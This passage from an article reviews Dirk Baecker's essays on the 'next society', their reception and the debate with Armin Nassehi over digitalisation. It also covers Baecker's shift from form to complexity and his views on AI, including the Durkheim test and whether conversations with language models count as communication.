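In "Was hält Gesellschaften zusammen?" ("What Holds Societies Together?"), a 2005 lecture, Baecker answers the question without appealing to shared values or a social contract. He argues that a society exists as long as one communication leads to another. In ancient society, rank helped decide whose requests people granted. Modern society relies more on what Luhmann called success media, such as money, power and love, which give people a reason to accept an offer they would otherwise refuse. A baker gives bread to a stranger for a few coins, although she owes him nothing. The next society would have to manage with the ties between unlike neighbours. Baecker published an English article with the same title in the journal *Criticism* in 2011, and the whole book came out in Spanish in 2018.

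This explains how a society continues, but people who ask what holds it together usually want to know more. Even enemies in a civil war communicate, through threats and ceasefires. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, would have asked why people help one another and accept common rules. Baecker's answer leaves this question open, and the question matters most in the next society, where he expects neither rank nor function to provide the rules.

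"Familienglück" ("Family Happiness") relies on Baecker's idea that society is self-similar, meaning that the same pattern recurs at every scale. Baecker therefore looks for cultural forms in everyday life as well as in philosophy, including in what people think a family is and what it owes itself. On this scheme, an ancient household was in order when everyone in it, slaves included, was in their proper place, while a modern couple has to keep its balance through new jobs and changing wishes.

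Klett (2013), in *Die Form des Kindes*, a study with a foreword by Baecker, sets out Luhmann's view that the modern family is the only system in society that includes its members as whole persons. A court deals with someone only as a plaintiff and a clinic only as a patient, but at the dinner table anyone may ask about the trial or the illness. The computer complicates this. A father can ask his daughter why she is sad, but perhaps neither of them knows why her phone keeps showing her certain videos, and they have to live with this even though it affects them both.

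The family is difficult to use as evidence of the computer's effects, though. Divorce rose steeply in many Western countries in the 1960s and 1970s, when more married women were taking paid work and hardly any household had a computer. A sociologist would have to separate these changes from later ones before attributing a new kind of family to the computer.

The last essay, "Das Relativitätsprinzip" ("The Principle of Relativity"), shares its name with the principle in physics that the laws of nature are the same for all observers in uniform motion, even though their measurements differ. Baecker's comparisons are similar in that he always asks how a society reproduces itself from its own earlier communications, but varies the medium. What counts as reasonable then also depends on the medium. Asking about a claim's purpose was a good test in Athens but achieves less in front of a screen. In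 the essay for HIIG, he supports a related idea, the "global contextualism" of Yehuda Elkana and Hannes Klöpper. They want universities to study particular cases in context instead of assuming, as the Enlightenment did, that European ideas of reason apply everywhere.

The principle applies to Baecker too. He compares four societies and draws conclusions, which he says readers learned to do with printed books. By his own account, then, he is describing the next society with a method from the modern one. He writes in the preface that cultural forms concern us all, and that we are wistful about the old ones and hesitant about the new, and he makes no exception for scholars.

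## Reception, objections and Baecker's revisions

General web searches found no reviews of the book from 2007 to 2009, but they did not cover the individual archives of German newspapers and journals, so reviews may well exist. Reichel applied Baecker's scheme to management in 2008. Niklas Bornhauser Neuber translated the essays into Spanish for the Santiago de Chile publisher Metales Pesados, and Baecker lists the translation under 2018. In Austria, the teaching chart *Medienepochen der Gesellschaft* reduces the four societies to one diagram. The literary website Litflow quoted the preface's remarks on the "next" in an editorial, and a notice headed *Wir müssen lernen, die Formatfrage zu stellen* ("We must learn to ask the question of format") points to an interview with Baecker about the "next literature".

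Sociologists have mostly borrowed the name or a question rather than the scheme. In *Mustern oder netzwerken?* (2020), the Frankfurt sociologist Thomas Scheffer takes the term "next society" from the essays but relies heavily on a book Baecker wrote eleven years later. Räwel's *Die nächste Gesellschaft* (2022) shares most of Baecker's title, but Räwel credits the term to Drucker and refers to Baecker only in a footnote.

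### Did the computer bring a break?

Baecker's most important opponent, the Munich sociologist Armin Nassehi, also works with Luhmann's theory. In *Muster* ("Patterns"), Nassehi (2019) argues that modern society was digital long before anyone built a computer. He starts by asking what problem digitalisation solves, because in his view a technology spreads only where a society can use it. Radio, for example, needed potential listeners and states that governed from a centre.

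*Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft* (Dittmar and Kirschsieper 2020), a review of *Muster*, explains Nassehi's answer. Modern society is too complex for anyone to see its regularities with the naked eye. In the 18th and 19th centuries, officials therefore began to turn features of the population into numbers and combine them, so that governments could work out how much food or how many sewers they would need. In the mid-20th century, reformers tried to open education to groups that had lacked access to it, and discovered how hard the social order was to change. Computers now reveal regularities in how people shop or choose a partner. Nassehi concludes that data processing came from centralising nation-states, not from the computer. He acknowledges that data collectors now include many companies and look for individual cases as well as averages.

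This explains why people took to computers so quickly, a question Baecker leaves open. A census clerk in 1850 who sorted households by street and number of children would understand what a supermarket does with loyalty cards.

Nassehi also argues that computers resemble the function systems. Scientists can produce endless rival theories because they sort all of them by one simple distinction, true or false, and a computer produces endless variety from zeros and ones. Dittmar and Kirschsieper find this less convincing. They argue that asking whether something is true lets scientists rule theories out, while zeros and ones exclude nothing, since programmers can build any software on them.

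In the text of his introduction, Nassehi discusses more than a dozen writers on digital life and announces the first social theory of the digital society, but he does not name Baecker. He comes close to answering him in a later remark, quoted by Scheffer, where he suspects that talk of projects stays too close to society's own description of itself. This would count against Baecker's control projects, whoever Nassehi had in mind. Managers and artists like to say that they work in projects, and a sociologist who repeats this may miss habits that have hardly changed. Philipps (2020), in *Die Gesellschaft in digital erzeugten Daten verdoppelt*, praises Nassehi for giving digitalisation a worthy place in Luhmann's theory and calls this overdue, but does not mention Baecker's attempt thirteen years earlier.

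The case for a break rests on how people use computers. Scheffer describes how they form and drop ties on digital platforms, in networks that cut across politics, the economy and science. He also cites Karin Knorr's study of financial traders, who take part in a worldwide market through the curves and figures on their screens. The trading happens on the screens, so they do more than display patterns in something that happens elsewhere. Unlike a population, which exists whether or not a census counts it, this market would not exist in its present form without the screens.

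Nassehi's memories also support Baecker's case. As a student he typed on a heavy East German machine, the Robotron 202, and every correction left a visible mark on the paper. With a computer he could revise a text without leaving a trace. Nassehi grants that this changed the status of the text, but he presents it as one of the technology's small everyday effects. For Baecker, the main problem is that results arrive without showing how they were produced.

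Räwel disagrees with both men. He objects that Nassehi reduces digitalisation to better statistics, which could change society only in degree. Räwel treats the technology itself as secondary. He thinks digital communication matters because it lets people put into practice the common belief that society consists of individuals and their actions. He compares this to Paul Watzlawick's story of a man who wants to borrow a hammer, persuades himself that his neighbour dislikes him, and storms over to shout at him. The neighbour will probably then be as rude as the man imagined. In the same way, a government that believes it can solve problems by addressing each person separately will use digital means to do so. Räwel's examples are the fight against the coronavirus and China's social credit system.

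His next society might therefore resemble one large organisation, whereas Baecker expects neighbours without an overall order. Baecker anticipated this idea in the first essay, where he describes attempts to organise all of society as an endless series that began with printing. He writes that no bureaucracy or planned economy is a match for society's unrest. But he was writing before a government could reach nearly every citizen by phone, so past failures are not enough to justify his confidence.

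Much of the dispute between Baecker and Nassehi disappears if one separates the causes of a new medium's spread from its effects. Fifteenth-century churches and universities wanted more books than scribes could copy, which helps to explain why printing spread, but not what readers would do with Luther's pamphlets. Similarly, Nassehi may be right about why states and firms wanted computers, and Baecker about how computers then affected them. The two still contradict each other on whether law, politics, science and the economy will keep their separate points of view. Dittmar and Kirschsieper note that these now appear side by side on one screen, and ask whether the systems are connecting in a new way, partly merging or giving way to another order. They say that Baecker's essays had raised such questions, while Nassehi does not pursue them.

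Scheffer leaves the matter to research in places such as courts, parliaments, laboratories and families. A judge, for example, might receive a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. If the lawyers can challenge it as they would any other evidence, the law has absorbed the computer, as Nassehi would expect. Baecker's description fits better if the estimate draws on purchases, contacts and health records and nobody can say in legal terms what is wrong with it.

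*Digitalisierung* (Baecker, 2026), a short book on the theory of digital media, comes closer to this second outcome. Baecker writes that all data are equal before the computer, so companies can combine political, religious and educational data without observing the distinctions that modern society taught people to make. He also reports that a person's previous behaviour and current contacts predict about 40 per cent of the variance in what they do. Both sides could cite this figure, since past behaviour is a pattern and contacts are a network.

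Peetz (2024) observed in *Kapitalismus, digital* that sociologists still disagreed. Besides the views of Baecker and Nassehi, he lists theories in which digital media help people set themselves apart or rank one another.

### One medium for a whole society

Baecker raises several objections to his own scheme on the first page of the preface. Photography, film, the telephone and television may matter as much as his four media. Language may not be a dissemination medium at all. Societies may be too varied to have one structural form and one cultural form each, and it may be impossible to assign each to a single dominant medium. He asks whether scholars would do better to begin with variety and ambiguity, as the Canadian media theorists Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan did.

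Innis argued that heavy, durable materials such as clay and stone suit rulers who want their rule to last, and that light ones such as papyrus suit rulers who govern large territories. Baecker would count all of these as writing and connect them to one kind of society, so his scheme leaves no room for asking, as a historian who follows Innis can, why two literate empires differed.

Baecker replies to the objections without refuting them. He says he was surprised how sharply just two questions distinguish social phenomena: what surplus a medium produces, and how people reduce it. He asks readers to forgive the repetition as he asks these questions of one subject after another.

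This is a reasonable defence of a working method, because a simple scheme that covers both theatres and firms can suggest comparisons that a richer one would obscure. But it is weak evidence that each society has one dominant medium, because the same author chose the categories, picked the examples and judged the fit. A better check would be to give several readers descriptions of families or firms, without dates or any mention of technology, and see whether they assign them to the same four types.

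In 2026 Baecker conceded more to McLuhan. He now begins his account of digital media by noting that they are electronic, like the telegraph, the telephone, radio and television. He recalls that McLuhan placed the break with the age of print in the near-instant transmission of events, and adds that users of digital media benefit from long practice with the older devices. On that view, the break began with the telegraph in the 19th century, and the computer continued it. Baecker then names features that set digital media apart, such as the ease of combining data and the dependence on program code. His answer is more careful than it was in 2007, but it distinguishes the computer less sharply from earlier electronic media.

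Pictures blur it further. Philipps points out that they have become more important in digital communication, and that people sometimes answer pictures only with other pictures, as with memes. In 2007 Baecker thought it hard to say no to a picture, but people can do so by replying to a politician's portrait with a mocking version of it.

### From form to complexity

In 2007 Baecker's best candidate for the cultural form of the next society was Spencer-Brown's concept of form. He later replaced it with complexity. His 2018 book *4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt* ("4.0, or The Gap the Computer Leaves") devotes a chapter to "complexity, neither causality nor chance". The Austrian chart puts complexity next to telos and equilibrium and leaves out form, as did Baecker's 2023 talk.

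The chapter title suggests why complexity might work better as a cultural form. A cultural form has to let people refuse something, and it was never clear what the concept of "form" would let them refuse. Suppose pupils' marks fall after a school introduces tablets. A head teacher guided by complexity can reject both the claim that the tablets caused the fall and the claim that it was bad luck. She would then look at how pupils, teachers and software had adjusted to one another. This rule is usable but not new, since good teachers knew it before they had computers.

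The change creates a difficulty, because "complexity" was also the name of the problem. Luhmann used the word for a situation with more possibilities than anyone can take up, and cultural forms are supposed to reduce those possibilities. In the chart, "social complexity" is something that people must reduce, and "complexity" is one of the means of reducing it. Baecker could answer that people cope with complexity by accepting it, but he would then have to explain how accepting it differs from giving up.

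According to its table of contents, the 2018 book begins with some general chapters and then covers politics, the economy, art, science, religion, education, love, law, the mass media, sport and health. Most of these are fields that Luhmann treated as function systems. Baecker still uses these divisions to organize his book, even though he expects them to weaken. The chapters may, however, describe how each field is changing.

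Baecker still uses form as a method in *Digitalisierung*, where he constructs a "calculus of the situation" meant to relate bodies, minds, society and technology. He calls it a demonstration, though not a proof, that nobody can compute society. He also gives chance a larger role. For him, data are chance events that someone has briefly halted, and they acquire a new meaning as soon as they come into contact with other data. He takes up the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's description of stochastic processes as chance plus selection, which fits both machine learning and the way one remark in a conversation limits what people can sensibly say next.

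The book's title appears with a line through it. According to Suhrkamp's English notice, *Digitalisation*, the line stands for society, the "spanner in the works". Baecker writes that digitalisation takes place both with society's help and against it. In 2007 he concentrated on what the computer would do to society. He now pays more attention to how people resist it and translate its results into their own terms. This brings him closer to Nassehi, who also refuses to treat technology as an outside force.

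### The Durkheim test

Baecker now describes machine intelligence as "alien", meaning that the way machine-learning models learn matches no known form of intelligence, not that it is hostile or conscious. He gives two reasons why the long-standing comparison of computers with human intelligence was misleading. Machines can copy a supposedly human ability such as intuition as soon as someone describes it precisely enough. And statistical prediction, which critics considered the limit of machines, is also common in human brains and in social life. The comparison also split human intelligence into imagination, emotion, social judgement and other abilities, which left no single standard to compare machines with.

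He therefore prefers the "Durkheim test" to Alan Turing's, in which a machine succeeds if a questioner cannot tell it from a human being. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star suggested the Durkheim test, named after Émile Durkheim, in 1989. Baecker (2025) explains in *Im physikalischen Register*, a review essay on Matteo Pasquinelli's social history of artificial intelligence, that a machine passes this test if it proves useful in the work of a community. One may perhaps say, he adds, that the machine then "takes part" in the community's communication. He thinks AI has probably passed.

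However, being useful is not enough to count as communicating. A railway timetable is useful, but it does not take part in conversation. In 2026 Baecker also requires that a machine can find its way cooperatively into social systems, including conversations with people. ELIZA, the program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, did this only through a trick, which was to answer whatever people typed with a sympathetic question.

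In the 2025 essay, Baecker also writes, following Pasquinelli, that AI calculates but does not yet distinguish, because it draws no line between itself and its surroundings. In his own theory, which builds on Spencer-Brown, everything starts with such a line. He therefore gives machines a place in society's work but denies that they perform the basic operation of a system.

### Conversations with machines

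Luhmann once guessed that consciousness might be easier for AI than communication, and Baecker repeated the guess in 2026. Language models are evidence against it, since they hold long conversations but nobody has established whether any of them is conscious.

An example shows how far Baecker's bolder claim of 2007, that computers were beginning to take part in communication, has come true. A tenant asks a language model to explain a letter from her landlord, and the model warns her about a deadline. When she replies that the deadline applies only to new tenants, the model revises its advice. She can separate the information (the date) from the decision to mention it, and she can reject either. Each contribution builds on the one before. This looks like communication by Luhmann's standard, whatever goes on inside the model, because he kept thoughts and communication apart.

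A critic can reply that the model has nothing at stake. If its advice is wrong, the tenant loses her flat, and she cannot hold the model accountable as she could a lawyer. Baecker himself still hesitates, writing in *Digitalisierung* that people live, machines calculate and communication communicates, "possibly some more than others". The evidence supports a limited version of the claim, namely that people now treat computer output as a contribution to a conversation and answer it accordingly.

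The same exchange also counts against his claim that users could only decide whether a result was useful to them here and now. The tenant can ask where the advice comes from and why the model gave it, the questions readers used to put to an author. But the model computes its explanation too, so the explanation may not describe how it produced the advice.

This leaves Baecker's claim that computers would remain opaque, or show "robust intransparency". In one respect he was too cautious, because language models are more opaque than the computers of 2007. Those computers mostly ran programs that people had written, and an engineer with enough time could often have traced a result. Developers train a language model on data and cannot work out its reasoning by reading the code. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside such a model, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large one arrives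 at its answers.

The tenant can still check an opaque model's advice against the text of the law, or ask a second model. Either way she compares texts to find errors, which Baecker regards as the habit of readers in the age of print. If she asks a second model, computers have produced both texts, and she cannot trace the origin of either.
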